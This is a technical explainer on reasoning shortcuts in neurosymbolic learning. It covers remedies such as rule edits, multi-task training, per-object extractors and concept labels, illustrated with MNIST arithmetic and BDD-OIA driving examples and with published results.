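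Even with both rules, the extractor can mistake pedestrians for red lights. The original driving rule ignores the green light, so the extractor can satisfy both rules by never reporting green. The developer also has to constrain the extractor's green-light predictions, by labelling the green light or by adding an answer that depends on it.

The counts measure how much each step achieves. Suppose the extractor is unrestricted and the training data contain all six scenes in which red and green do not occur together.

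| What constrains the extractor | Readings |
|---|---|
| driving rule only | 2² × 6⁴ = 5,184 |
| driving rule and "never red and green" | 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024 |
| the same, with green lights always read correctly | 3³ = 27 |

The last 27 readings all concern frames without a green light, where a pedestrian and a red light are still interchangeable. If the extractor recognises pedestrians the same way whatever the light shows, 4 readings remain, all of which get the pedestrians right. If it also recognises red lights the same way with or without a pedestrian, only the intended reading remains. So the edit works well only when combined with a restriction on the extractor.

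The added rule must also be true. A dashcam frame at a junction can show a red light for one lane and a green light for another, so a rule that the two never appear together would forbid the correct reading.

Such edits don't work for arithmetic. To stop an extractor from reading a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6, a rule would have to forbid 3 and 6 from appearing together, but they are a valid pair of digits to add. Marconato and colleagues warned in 2023 that it can be impossible to add constraints without also ruling out the intended concepts.

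### Repairing the rules automatically

Where edits are possible, software can propose them. The companion algorithm in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, called greedy repair, repeats three steps until the solver finds no more shortcuts:

1. Find any shortcut.
2. Pick a network output to which the shortcut gives the wrong label.
3. Add a rule that fixes this output's label to the intended one.

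In the earlier example with four kinds of image, labelled 0 to 3, the outer two labels add up to 3 and so do the middle two. This task has seven one-to-one shortcuts. Fixing the second label to 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves only the shortcut that swaps 0 and 3. Fixing the first label to 0 removes that one, so two added rules are enough to eliminate all seven.

Each round eliminates at least the shortcut it found and never excludes the intended reading, so with $k$ shortcuts the algorithm stops after at most $k$ rounds. This bound is of little use when $k$ is above 10,000. The number of outputs gives a better bound, because each round fixes an output that was still free.

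The number of rules a task needs depends on how its outputs constrain one another. In the earlier example, where each label is one more than the last, modulo 3, fixing one label determines the other two. When the rules split the outputs into groups that don't interact, each ambiguous group needs its own rule.

Takemura and colleagues compared greedy repair with a random variant on the eight rsbench tasks. They allowed labels to repeat and stopped after 100 rounds. The table gives the average number of rules added.

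| Task | Outputs | Rules added, greedy | Rules added, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLogic (XOR version) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNAdd-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MNMath | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kand-Logic | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1 (80% of runs) |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |

A rule such as "this kind of image is a 1" carries the same information as a concept label. On the arithmetic tasks, one or two such rules are enough. On Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, greedy repair fixed every output, which amounts to labelling all the concepts.

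The greedy algorithm's failures on SDD-OIA are puzzling, because no shortcut can remain once all 21 outputs have their intended labels. The algorithm as described should therefore finish within 21 rounds. The paper attributes the failure to weak rules, which let each fixed label remove too few readings, but that would only make the repair slow. The implementation used in the experiment probably differs from the published steps.

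Greedy repair doesn't look for the smallest set of rules. Finding that set is NP-hard when the developer chooses from a list of candidate rules that may each fix several outputs. The proof starts from a task with no rules, so every output needs fixing. Choosing the fewest candidates that together fix all the outputs is then the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. For a handful of outputs, a developer can still try every combination.

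### Asking for several answers about the same input

If the rules themselves can't change, a developer can add a task. In multi-task training, one extractor serves several tasks that share their concepts but have different rules, and training minimises the sum of their losses. The intended reading minimises every loss at once, so any other reading has to do so too if it is to match the total. With $T$ tasks, and $\beta^*_t$ for the function by which the rules of task $t$ turn concepts into an answer, the shortcut count becomes

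$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{\mathbf{g} \in \mathrm{supp}(\mathbf{G})} \bigwedge_{t=1}^{T} \beta^*_t(\alpha(\mathbf{g})) = \beta^*_t(\mathbf{g}) \Big\} - 1.$$

A reading remains possible only if it gives the right answer to every task on every training example, as if all the rules were joined with "and".

The toy task from the first section, where images of a 4 and a 5 add up to 9 and images of a 3 and a 2 add up to 5, illustrates the effect of extra answers.

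| Answers supplied for each pair | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum and the product determine the two values but not which image has which value. For example, two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 must be the roots of $t^2 - 9t + 20 = 0$, which are 4 and 5. The extractor can still swap the 4 with the 5, the 3 with the 2, or both, which makes three shortcuts. Adding other answers that ignore the order of the digits, such as the larger of the two, would leave the same three. The comparison removes them because its answer changes when the digits swap places, even though on its own it is much less informative than the product.

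Overlapping pairs can also break the swap, and a 2023 experiment by Marconato and colleagues relies on this. Their dataset, MNIST-AddMul, has three kinds of pair: 0 with 1, 0 with 2, and 1 with 3. The sums allow exactly one shortcut, which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. With the products, the 0 must be read as 0, but the 1 and the 3 can trade values and the 2 can take any value. Only the intended reading satisfies both the sums and the products. The researchers trained three designs ten times each on sums, on products and on both, with an extractor that processes each digit separately. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100.

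| Design | Training answers | F1, answers | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | sums | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | products | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepProbLog | both | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Semantic Loss | sums | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | products | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Semantic Loss | both | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Logic Tensor Network | sums | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Network | products | 98.1 | 78.1 |
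| Logic Tensor Network | both | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The benefit is very large, and it is the same for all three designs. The rows for sums also show how badly a low count can mislead. The task has one shortcut and one intended reading, yet the concept scores are at zero for every design. (For DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network, the poor answers suggest that training partly failed as well.)

Adding a task requires a second set of answers. Anyone who knows the digits in a sum can also compute their product, but a dashcam dataset has only the actions that someone recorded. Suppose annotators also marked what an ambulance should do in each frame during an emergency, when it must stop for pedestrians but may pass red lights. A red light without a pedestrian would then have a different emergency answer from a pedestrian. With complete data on these two concepts, an unrestricted extractor would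 have 4 possible readings instead of 27, and all four would identify pedestrians correctly. They would differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present, because the light doesn't affect either answer in that case.

Multi-task training takes less annotation work than it may seem, since the annotators only judge an action. But they have to look at the pedestrian to do it, so this saves little work over labelling pedestrians directly when there are few concepts. Multi-task training is most attractive when the extra answers already exist for another purpose.

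### Choosing examples that rule out more readings

More varied inputs can have the same effect as more answers. In the toy task, adding a training example that pairs two images of a 5 with the answer 10 leaves only the 3 and the 2 in doubt, as the first section showed. If the developer also adds an example that pairs a 5 and a 3 with the answer 8, an extractor that reads each image separately must read both the 3 and the 2 correctly to get every answer right.

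The second example is not enough alone either, because it leaves six readings. With 5 + 3 but not 5 + 5, the extractor can raise its values for 3 and 4 by one and lower its values for 5 and 2 by one without changing any sum. Linking the digits to each other does not prevent this kind of shift, but including 5 + 5 does, because lowering the value for 5 by one lowers that sum by two.

MNAdd-EvenOdd has exactly this weakness. Its even pairs are 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 4 + 8 and 2 + 8, and its odd pairs are 1 + 5, 1 + 9, 3 + 9 and 3 + 7. The even digits can shift in six ways within the range 0 to 9, and so can the odd digits, which gives 36 readings. (Marconato and colleagues put the number at 49 in 2023, but enumeration gives 36, in line with the 35 shortcuts that Takemura and colleagues found.)

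How many shortcuts remain depends on which example the developer adds. Adding a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9 links the even digits to the odd ones but still leaves six readings, because both groups can shift together. Adding a 0 and a 1 with the answer 1 leaves only the intended reading. To keep that sum, any shift would have to lower one of the two digits. The 0 cannot go lower, and lowering the 1 would force the 9 up to 10, which is not a digit, because the 1 and the 9 must still add up to 10. This one kind of example therefore removes all 35 shortcuts. Adding new images of the old pairs would not remove any, even if there were thousands of them. A developer can use the solvers from the previous section to compare candidate examples before collecting any.

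Extra examples can rule out only readings that give a wrong answer in at least one scene. The 26 shortcuts of the two-concept driving rule give the right answer in every possible scene, so even exhaustive data removes none of them. Counting the shortcuts that would survive complete data, before collecting more, shows how many would remain however much is collected. If that number is high, other methods are a better use of effort.

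### Rules that discourage a reading without forbidding it

Experts often know things about concepts that are usually true, like the rule about red and green lights. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, propose a way to use such knowledge without the risk of forbidding a correct reading. They collect it in an ontology, a set of formal statements about how concepts relate, and give each statement $j$ a weight $\lambda_j$. A combination of concepts $\mathbf{c}$ then has a penalty

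$$E(\mathbf{c}) = \sum_j \lambda_j v_j(\mathbf{c}),$$

where $v_j(\mathbf{c})$ is 0 if the combination satisfies the statement and at most 1 if it doesn't. The probability of an answer becomes

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{c} \in S(\mathbf{y})} p(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{x})\, e^{-\beta E(\mathbf{c})}}{\sum_{\mathbf{c}} p(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{x})\, e^{-\beta E(\mathbf{c})}},$$

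where the number $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the penalties. The rules and the ontology together form a circuit of sums and products, which software builds once. It avoids adding up every combination separately at each training step.

Suppose an extractor gives red a probability of 1 and green a probability of 0.5 for the same light. With $\beta\lambda = 1$ for the statement that a light cannot be both red and green, the weight of "red and green" is multiplied by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and the probability of green falls from 0.5 to 0.37/1.37 ≈ 0.27. A hard rule would lower it to zero.

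Soft penalties, however, don't reduce the number of shortcuts. Once an extractor puts all its probability on one combination that implies the right answer, the numerator and denominator of the answer's probability both equal $e^{-\beta E(\mathbf{c})}$, so the answer gets probability 1 however heavy the penalty. An extractor that reports a pedestrian as a red light beside a green one is therefore still optimal. The penalties can only steer training while the extractor spreads its probability over several combinations, or correct its output afterwards. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge this cancellation in their proof.

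The method was tested with ten runs per task. The table compares its average concept F1, from 0 to 1, with that of three other models: a similar circuit-based model without an ontology, one that treats the whole ontology as hard rules, and one with full concept labels.

| Task | No ontology | Hard ontology | Soft ontology | Full concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 0.279 | 0.330 | 0.362 | 0.456 |
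| MNLogic (three bits) | 0.776 | 0.520 | 0.780 | 1.000 |
| MNIST-Add | 0.213 | 0.267 | 0.498 | 0.991 |
| MNAdd-Half | 0.272 | 0.298 | 0.403 | 0.703 |

The gain on the driving task is small. With the soft penalties switched off and everything else kept, the score was 0.332, so the penalties themselves account for a gain of about 0.03. The model's confidence in its concepts did not become more accurate, and its calibration error of 0.351 was the highest in the comparison. On MNLogic, the soft ontology made no measurable difference, but the hard one made results considerably worse.

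The large gain on MNIST-Add came from a statement in the ontology that gave the fixed order in which the researchers had arranged the digits. The sums do not reveal this order, and without the statement the score dropped to 0.260. The statement serves the same purpose as asking whether the first digit is larger, and someone has to know it in advance. The extractor alone scored 0.498. When the researchers used the rules, the ontology and the predicted answer to pick the best combination, the score rose to 0.915 and nine of the ten runs came close to the intended digits, so anyone who reuses the extractor without the ontology gets worse concepts.

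The effect of an error in the ontology depends on whether it favours the shortcut. Deleting statements at random lowered the corrected scores gradually, whereas adding a statement that favours the shortcut pulled the predictions towards the shortcut, more strongly as the statement's weight grew. With fixed weights, the method cannot learn which statements are unreliable.

### Rules that a model can satisfy trivially

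A rule of the form "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false. A model can therefore satisfy it by never predicting P, without learning anything about Q. The driving rule is an equivalence, so the model must predict at least one hazard in a frame labelled "stop" and cannot satisfy the rule by never predicting hazards.

Takemura and Inoue (2026) study the problem in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* using a digit classifier that has labels for every digit except 6. Instead of those labels, it gets the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 after a half turn. The classifier can satisfy this rule by never predicting 9 for a turned image, in which case it never learns what a 6 looks like.

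The usual training penalties make this escape easy. If the model predicts P and Q independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it breaks the rule with probability $p(1-q)$. Lowering $p$ reduces this probability at a rate of $1-q$, and raising $q$ reduces it at a rate of $p$. At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$ these rates are 0.9 and 0.5, so training pushes $p$ down almost twice as hard as it pushes $q$ up.

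Takemura and Inoue instead encode the program as a matrix whose columns each represent an elementary statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", or its negation. Each constraint becomes a rule that derives an extra statement whenever the constraint fails, and training penalises the model if that statement is true. The matrix operations measure the violation of "P implies Q" as $\max(0, p - q)$. Lowering $p$ and raising $q$ now reduce the violation equally, and training stops pushing $p$ down once it is no greater than $q$.

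This makes training less likely to end in the trivial solution but doesn't rule it out, since $p = q = 0$ still gives no penalty. Training needs something else, such as labelled images of the 9, to keep the model predicting P where it should.

Takemura and Inoue report that their method significantly reduces both this problem and ordinary reasoning shortcuts on variants of MNIST, compared with methods based on soft probabilities. However, the rules may explain much of the reduction in ordinary shortcuts. In their version of MNAdd-Half, the rule for the sum 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second to be a 3, rather than accepting any two digits that add up to 5. The other three rules also specify their digits, so any method that enforces all four must read the digits as intended. Because these rules provide the information that concept labels would, the result doesn't show that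 the matrix encoding could find the digits from ordinary addition.

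## Limiting what the concept extractor can learn

A developer can build the concept extractor so that it cannot represent a wrong reading, whereas new rules, tasks and examples exclude one by making it give a wrong answer somewhere. The main way to do this is separate processing (architectural disentanglement), in which the extractor runs on each object in the input separately. In MNIST-Add, one network reads the first image and outputs a digit, then the same network does the same for the second image, so neither output can depend on the other image.

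This prevents shortcuts that exchange objects or mix information between them. An extractor that takes in both images can report the second digit first and the first digit second. It can also read a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6, but read both digits correctly in every other pair. All the sums stay right in both cases. A network that receives one image at a time can do neither. (The independence assumption, which a later section covers, is a different restriction, because it lets every prediction depend on the whole input.)

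With separate processing, the concept remapping has the form

$$\alpha(g_1, \dots, g_k) = \big(\bar\alpha(g_1), \dots, \bar\alpha(g_k)\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of objects and $\bar\alpha$ is a single function from true values to predicted ones. For two digits, an unrestricted remapping can send each of the 100 pairs to any of the 100 pairs, which gives 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. The function $\bar\alpha$ only chooses a value for each of ten digits, which gives 10¹⁰.

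If the training data contain all 100 digit pairs, an unrestricted extractor can read the digits in about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways that fit every sum. If it must process each digit separately, only the intended reading fits, because the data include each digit paired with itself, and that sum determines the digit's value.

### The XOR of two bits

Some rules leave a shortcut even when the network reads each object alone. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues give the example of the XOR of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. When the training data contain all four combinations, an unrestricted extractor can map each one to either of the two combinations with the same XOR.

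| True bits | Answer | Predicted bits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

The four choices are independent, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings fit. One is intended and the other 15 are shortcuts.

A network that processes each bit separately only has to learn which label to assign to a 0 and which to a 1, so there are only four possible mappings.

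| Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | XOR for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Fits the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes (intended) |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes (both bits flipped) |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no |

Processing each bit separately removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts, because in each of those at least one output depends on the other bit. The remaining shortcut, which flips both bits, survives because flipping both doesn't change whether they match.

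This shortcut disappears with three bits, because flipping all three would make every answer wrong. But if each bit had its own network, any two networks could still flip their bits without changing the answer.

### Training with and without separate processing

Marconato and colleagues also repeated the training in the first section's parity and addition experiments with separate processing as the only remedy. The table shows the share of well-fitted runs that learned a shortcut.

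| Task | Extractor reads | Readings that fit | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | all bits together | 65,536 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of three bits | each bit alone | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of two digits | both images together | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | each image alone | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

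The effect was close to the largest possible, and it required no concept labels. This matches the theory, because both tasks have a shortcut count of zero once the network processes each object alone. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks also differed in other ways. For parity, a linear layer replaced a small network with a hidden layer, and the single-digit network had twice as many filters as the one for pairs.

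The percentages also leave out runs that fitted the answers poorly, so they don't show whether separate processing makes training more likely to succeed. Both tasks had complete training data. The MNIST-AddMul models in the previous section also processed each digit separately, but those trained only on sums still learned the wrong concepts.

### How accurate answers limit errors in the concepts

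The identifiability theorem in the first section covers only predictors that fit the answers perfectly. Real models make some mistakes, so a developer needs to know how many concepts a model can get wrong while getting only a few answers wrong. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) answers this for a single classifier that reads $k$ objects one at a time. The paper assumes that the rules are known and that each training example contains $k$ objects drawn independently from the same distribution.

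In their analysis, the concept risk $R_C$ is the probability that the classifier misreads an object, and the answer risk $R_Y$ is the probability that its readings imply a wrong answer. (Both are plain error rates, unlike the logarithmic risks in the work on knowledge complexity.) Their condition, $k$-unambiguity, concerns examples in which all the objects have the same value. It requires that

$$\beta^*(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta^*(c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'.$$

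Sums meet this condition because $k$ copies of $c$ add up to $kc$, which is different for each $c$. Products of digits also meet it because $c^k$ is different for each $c$. The XOR of two bits does not meet it because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

The condition is necessary because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution of objects, including one that always produces the same image. If that image shows a $c$, the only answer in the training data is $\beta^*(c, \dots, c)$. A classifier that labels the image $c'$ goes undetected if $c'$ repeated $k$ times gives the same answer.

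Wang and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient. As the answer risk approaches zero,

$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big).$$

The $k$-th root comes from a short argument. With $n$ possible values, there are $n(n-1)$ kinds of mistake, such as reading a 3 as an 8. Let $p_{ab}$ be the probability that an object has value $a$ and the classifier reads it as $b$. All $k$ objects in an example suffer this same mistake with probability $p_{ab}^k$, and by the condition the answer is then wrong. The answer risk is therefore at least the sum of $p_{ab}^k$ over all the kinds of mistake. For a given concept risk, that sum is smallest when all the mistakes are equally likely, which gives

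$$R_Y \ge \frac{R_C^k}{(n(n-1))^{k-1}}, \quad \text{so} \quad R_C \le (n(n-1))^{(k-1)/k}\, R_Y^{1/k}.$$

This bound weakens quickly as $k$ grows. Even without the factor in front, an answer risk of 1% only limits the concept risk to 10% for two objects and about 32% for four. If the condition fails, a low answer risk may not guarantee a low concept risk. With XOR, for example, a classifier that flips every bit has an answer risk of 0 and a concept risk of 1.

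The number of training examples that the theorem requires grows accordingly. For a concept risk below $\epsilon$, its main factor is

$$\frac{n^{2k-2}}{\epsilon^k}.$$

With ten digits and a target of 10% wrong concepts, this factor is 10⁴ for two objects, and each further object multiplies it by 1,000, so it reaches 10¹⁰ for four. The full expression also grows with the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different ways of classifying objects the network can represent. The expression gives a number of examples that is sufficient in the worst case, so a particular task may need far fewer.

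Addition needs far fewer examples because it meets a second condition, 1-unambiguity, which requires a position where changing the value always changes the answer, whatever the other values are. Every position in a sum has this property. Products don't meet the condition, because changing one factor has no effect when another is 0. For example, 0 × 1 × 1 and 0 × 1 × 2 are both 0. When both conditions hold, the concept risk is at most proportional to the answer risk once the answer risk is small, and the main factor in the number of examples falls to $1/\epsilon$.

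Adding two digits shows why both conditions matter. The model misreads exactly one of the two images with probability $2R_C(1-R_C)$, which always makes the sum wrong. If at most 1% of the sums are wrong, the concept risk $R_C$ must be either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The first bound, with $n = 10$ and $k = 2$, limits the concept risk to √0.9 ≈ 95%, which excludes the upper range, so the model misreads at most about one digit in 200. XOR has the same two ranges, but nothing excludes the upper one, which contains the flip, with a concept risk of 100%.

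In experiments, too, sums are much easier to learn from than the general bound suggests. When Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums with known weights, accuracy exceeded 98% even with ten images per sum.

The guarantee depends on how the examples arise. If the objects are independent, any digit that occurs will sometimes be paired with itself. MNAdd-EvenOdd never pairs a digit with itself, so it can have 35 shortcuts even though addition is unambiguous. Using a separate classifier for each position also weakens the guarantee. If the first image is always a 1 and the second always a 7, the first classifier can answer 7 and the second 1, and their errors cancel out. Wang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that no classifier is always wrong. Marconato and colleagues note that extending the bound to extractors that don't process objects separately is an open problem.

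### Where separate processing falls short

Processing objects separately requires an input that splits into objects and concepts that each belong to one object. Digits in separate images meet both requirements, but a dashcam frame isn't already divided into objects. Some of its concepts, like whether the road is clear, describe the entire scene. Others depend on context. For example, a close crop of a red light doesn't show which lane the light controls.

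In the BDD-OIA experiments, Marconato and colleagues had one network predict all 21 concepts from 2,048 numbers that summarised the frame. They preprocessed the images with a pretrained object detector, but the network still received information about the whole scene at once. Their formula gives about 10⁹⁰³ readings for this setup, even though it treats the concepts for going forward, turning left and turning right as separate groups.

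A developer could instead crop out each object and classify the crops separately. This requires bounding boxes, either from annotators or from a detector already trained on labelled boxes. If the detector also outputs class labels, these provide much of the concept labelling, and any improvement in the concepts may come from the labels rather than from classifying objects separately.

The detector's mistakes also affect training. Suppose it misses a pedestrian in a frame labelled "stop" and returns only a crop of a green light. The predictor can fit that label only by reading the green light as a hazard. If this happens in 20 of every 1,000 frames where the detector returns only a green light, probabilistic logic does best by giving each such light a 2% chance of being a hazard, which is a small bias. But Abductive Learning must pick a definite concept combination for each of those 20 frames,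 so it would train the extractor on 20 false hazards. Duplicate boxes are harmless under the driving rule, which requires only one hazard to stop, but they would cause errors under a rule that counts or adds objects.

Even with perfect crops, shortcuts remain if the rules treat two values alike. Suppose every crop shows a pedestrian, a red light or something harmless, and the car must stop if any crop shows a hazard. The frames labelled "go" force the network to read harmless objects correctly, but it can still read pedestrians and red lights each as either hazard. Four readings therefore fit, far fewer than the 27 for an unrestricted extractor. One is correct, and the other three are shortcuts, including the one from the first section that calls every hazard a red light.

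In general, a relabelling $\pi$ of the values survives separate processing if

$$\beta^*(\pi(g_1), \dots, \pi(g_k)) = \beta^*(g_1, \dots, g_k)$$

for every combination in the training data. The flip in XOR is one such relabelling.

Symmetry of this kind probably also explains why separate processing reportedly fails to prevent shortcuts on Kandinsky tasks, the puzzles with coloured shapes that include Kand-Logic. Marconato and colleagues list this failure in their overview, but their list is only a rough guide, since it marks separate processing as untested on arithmetic despite the 2023 results on sums. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the pattern depends only on which objects match in colour and which match in shape. A network can then permute the colours in 3! = 6 ways and the shapes in 6 ways without changing any answer, which gives 36 readings. If the rules also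 treat colour and shape alike, the network can report one as the other, which doubles the number to 72. Cropping each object cannot prevent this, because its colour and shape are in the same crop.

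## Labelling the concepts

Even with each object cropped, the network may still output "red" for another colour. A person can settle this by labelling a few objects. Concept supervision adds such labels to the training data and penalises the extractor when its predictions differ from them. Dense supervision labels every concept in every example, while partial supervision labels only some concepts or some examples.

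If an example has labels $g_i$ for the concepts in a set $I$, its training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) \;-\; w \sum_{i \in I} \log p(C_i = g_i \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the answer, and $w$ is a weight the developer chooses. Examples without concept labels contribute only the first term.

In the first section, a correct extractor and one that swapped the two hazards both gave "stop" a probability of 0.9901 on a frame with only a pedestrian. If the frame is also labelled "pedestrian", the second term (with $w = 1$) adds −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 to the correct extractor's loss and −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the other's, so their losses are no longer equal.

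When the labels, answers and rules all agree, the intended reading minimises both terms, so the weight doesn't change which solution is best. The weight matters when they conflict, and it can also affect whether training reaches the best solution.

### How labels lower the count

A reading now has to fit the labels as well as the answers. Write $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of concept combinations that have labels, and $\alpha_i(\mathbf{g})$ for the value that a remapping predicts for concept $i$. The shortcut count then keeps only the remappings that also satisfy

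$$\alpha_i(\mathbf{g}) = g_i \quad \text{for every labelled concept } i \text{ and every } \mathbf{g} \text{ in } \mathcal{S}.$$

The toy task with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 had 60 readings. Labelling one image of a 4 fixes the value of the 4, and the sum then fixes the 5, which leaves the 6 readings of the other pair. Labelling a 3 as well fixes that pair, so two labels leave only the intended reading. If the second label were on the 5 instead, 6 readings would remain.

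This count assumes that the network classifies every image of a 4 the same way. With only one labelled image of a 4, it could memorise that image and classify other 4s differently, so methods designed for one or a few labels per concept need a way to extend a label to similar images.

Labels can also be ambiguous. The Kandinsky example in the previous section had 72 readings, because a network could permute the three colours, permute the three shapes and swap colour with shape. Suppose someone labels a red triangle and a blue square. These labels fix two colours and two shapes, which determines the third of each. But a network also matches both labels if it reports every triangle as red and every square as blue, and every red object as a triangle and every blue object as a square. So two readings remain until someone labels, say, a red square.

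### When every combination needs a label

These small numbers depend on the network processing each object separately. A network that processes the whole input at once can treat each combination of concepts as a separate case, so a label for one combination may not affect the others.

In the driving rule with two concepts, three combinations give "stop": a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together. With no labels, 27 readings are possible. Labelling one of these combinations leaves 9, labelling two leaves 3, and labelling all three leaves only the intended reading. For example, if the labels cover frames with only a red light and frames with both hazards, the extractor can read all of those correctly and still report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian alone.

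*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, the short 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues, gives the general formula for an unrestricted extractor with complete data. If $|S_{\mathbf{y}}|$ combinations imply the answer $\mathbf{y}$ and $\nu_{\mathbf{y}}$ of them have labels for all their concepts, the number of readings is

$$\prod_{\mathbf{y}} |S_{\mathbf{y}}|^{\,|S_{\mathbf{y}}| - \nu_{\mathbf{y}}}.$$

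Labelling a combination removes its factor of $|S_{\mathbf{y}}|$ from the product, so the product reaches 1 only when every combination that shares its answer with another has a label. With the green light included, the driving rule has 186,624 readings, and labelling seven of the eight combinations can still leave 6 of them.

In the worst case, $k$ binary concepts require labels for all $2^k$ combinations. That is 8 combinations for three concepts, 1,024 for ten and about 2.1 million for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA.

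If the extractor were restricted so that each predicted concept could depend only on its own true value, two fully labelled frames would be enough, one with every concept present and one with none. The first would fix the extractor's output for each concept when it is present, and the second would fix the output when it is absent. An ordinary image network doesn't meet this condition, because each output can depend on the whole frame. If it trained on just those two frames, it could use a red light as evidence of a pedestrian.

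### Enough labels on paper, too few in training

If the count of reasoning shortcuts is zero, the best solution is the intended one, but training may not find it. Marconato and colleagues tested partial labels in 2023 on MNAdd-EvenOdd, whose training pairs never mix even and odd digits. They labelled only the 4 and the 9, which should be enough if the model reads each digit separately. The 4 determines the 6 and the 8 through the sums, and these determine the 0 and the 2. The 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way.

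The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs, from 0 to 100.

| Design | Answers, no labels | Concepts, no labels | Answers, 4 and 9 labelled | Concepts, 4 and 9 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.3 | 21.5 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 0.2 |

The labels made almost no difference to two of the three designs. DeepProbLog did not learn even the two labelled digits, and its answers were poor, so training had got stuck short of the optimum. The Logic Tensor Network fitted the sums with a shortcut that used only three digit values. The researchers gave its concept labels a weight of only 0.01 because they found that heavier weights interfered with its main objective. They also tuned the models for answer accuracy first, which is common practice but works against the labels.

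The Semantic Loss model learned the 4 and the 9 but did not transfer this knowledge to the other eight digits. Its score of 21.5 is about what two correct digits out of ten would give. A separate neural layer produces its answers, so it can get a sum right even when the digits it predicts don't add up to that sum.

Adding a term that encourages the model to use all ten digit values (explained in a later section) raised the concept scores to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for the Logic Tensor Network, but only to 41.5 for the Semantic Loss. A developer who relies on a few labels should therefore check that the trained model fits them, because otherwise the count does not apply to that model.

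### Labelling every frame of BDD-OIA

The driving experiment used annotators' labels for all 21 concepts in each of BDD-OIA's roughly 16,000 training frames. Three of the concepts are reasons to move forward (a green light, traffic to follow, a clear road), and six are reasons to stop, including red lights, traffic signs and people. The other twelve are reasons for or against turning, six for left turns and six for right turns.

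Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this dataset with and without the labels, trying concept weights of 0.1, 1 and 5. They compared it with two other models. The first was an extractor that learned from the labels alone, with the rules applied afterwards. The second was CBM-AUC, an earlier model that also learns some unlabelled concepts and uses a linear layer instead of the rules.

| Model | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
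|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| DeepProbLog, actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. They also reduced the standard deviation of the concept score across ten runs from 6.2 to 0.1, presumably because runs without labels ended in different shortcuts. Training on both the actions and the concept labels raised the action score by 3.4 points over training on the labels alone but barely changed the concept score.

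A concept score of 60.5 is still low for a model with a label for every concept in every frame, and the labels for left turns are clearly part of the problem. The rules allow a left turn only if at least one of three enabling concepts is present (a left-turn lane, a green light for the left or traffic turning left) and none of three obstructing concepts is. In many frames labelled "turn left", the annotators had marked the enabling concepts as absent. The annotation is also uneven. The dataset's published tally has 2,536 positive labels for the six left-side concepts and 24,941 for the six right-side ones, and real roads are unlikely to differ that much between left and right.

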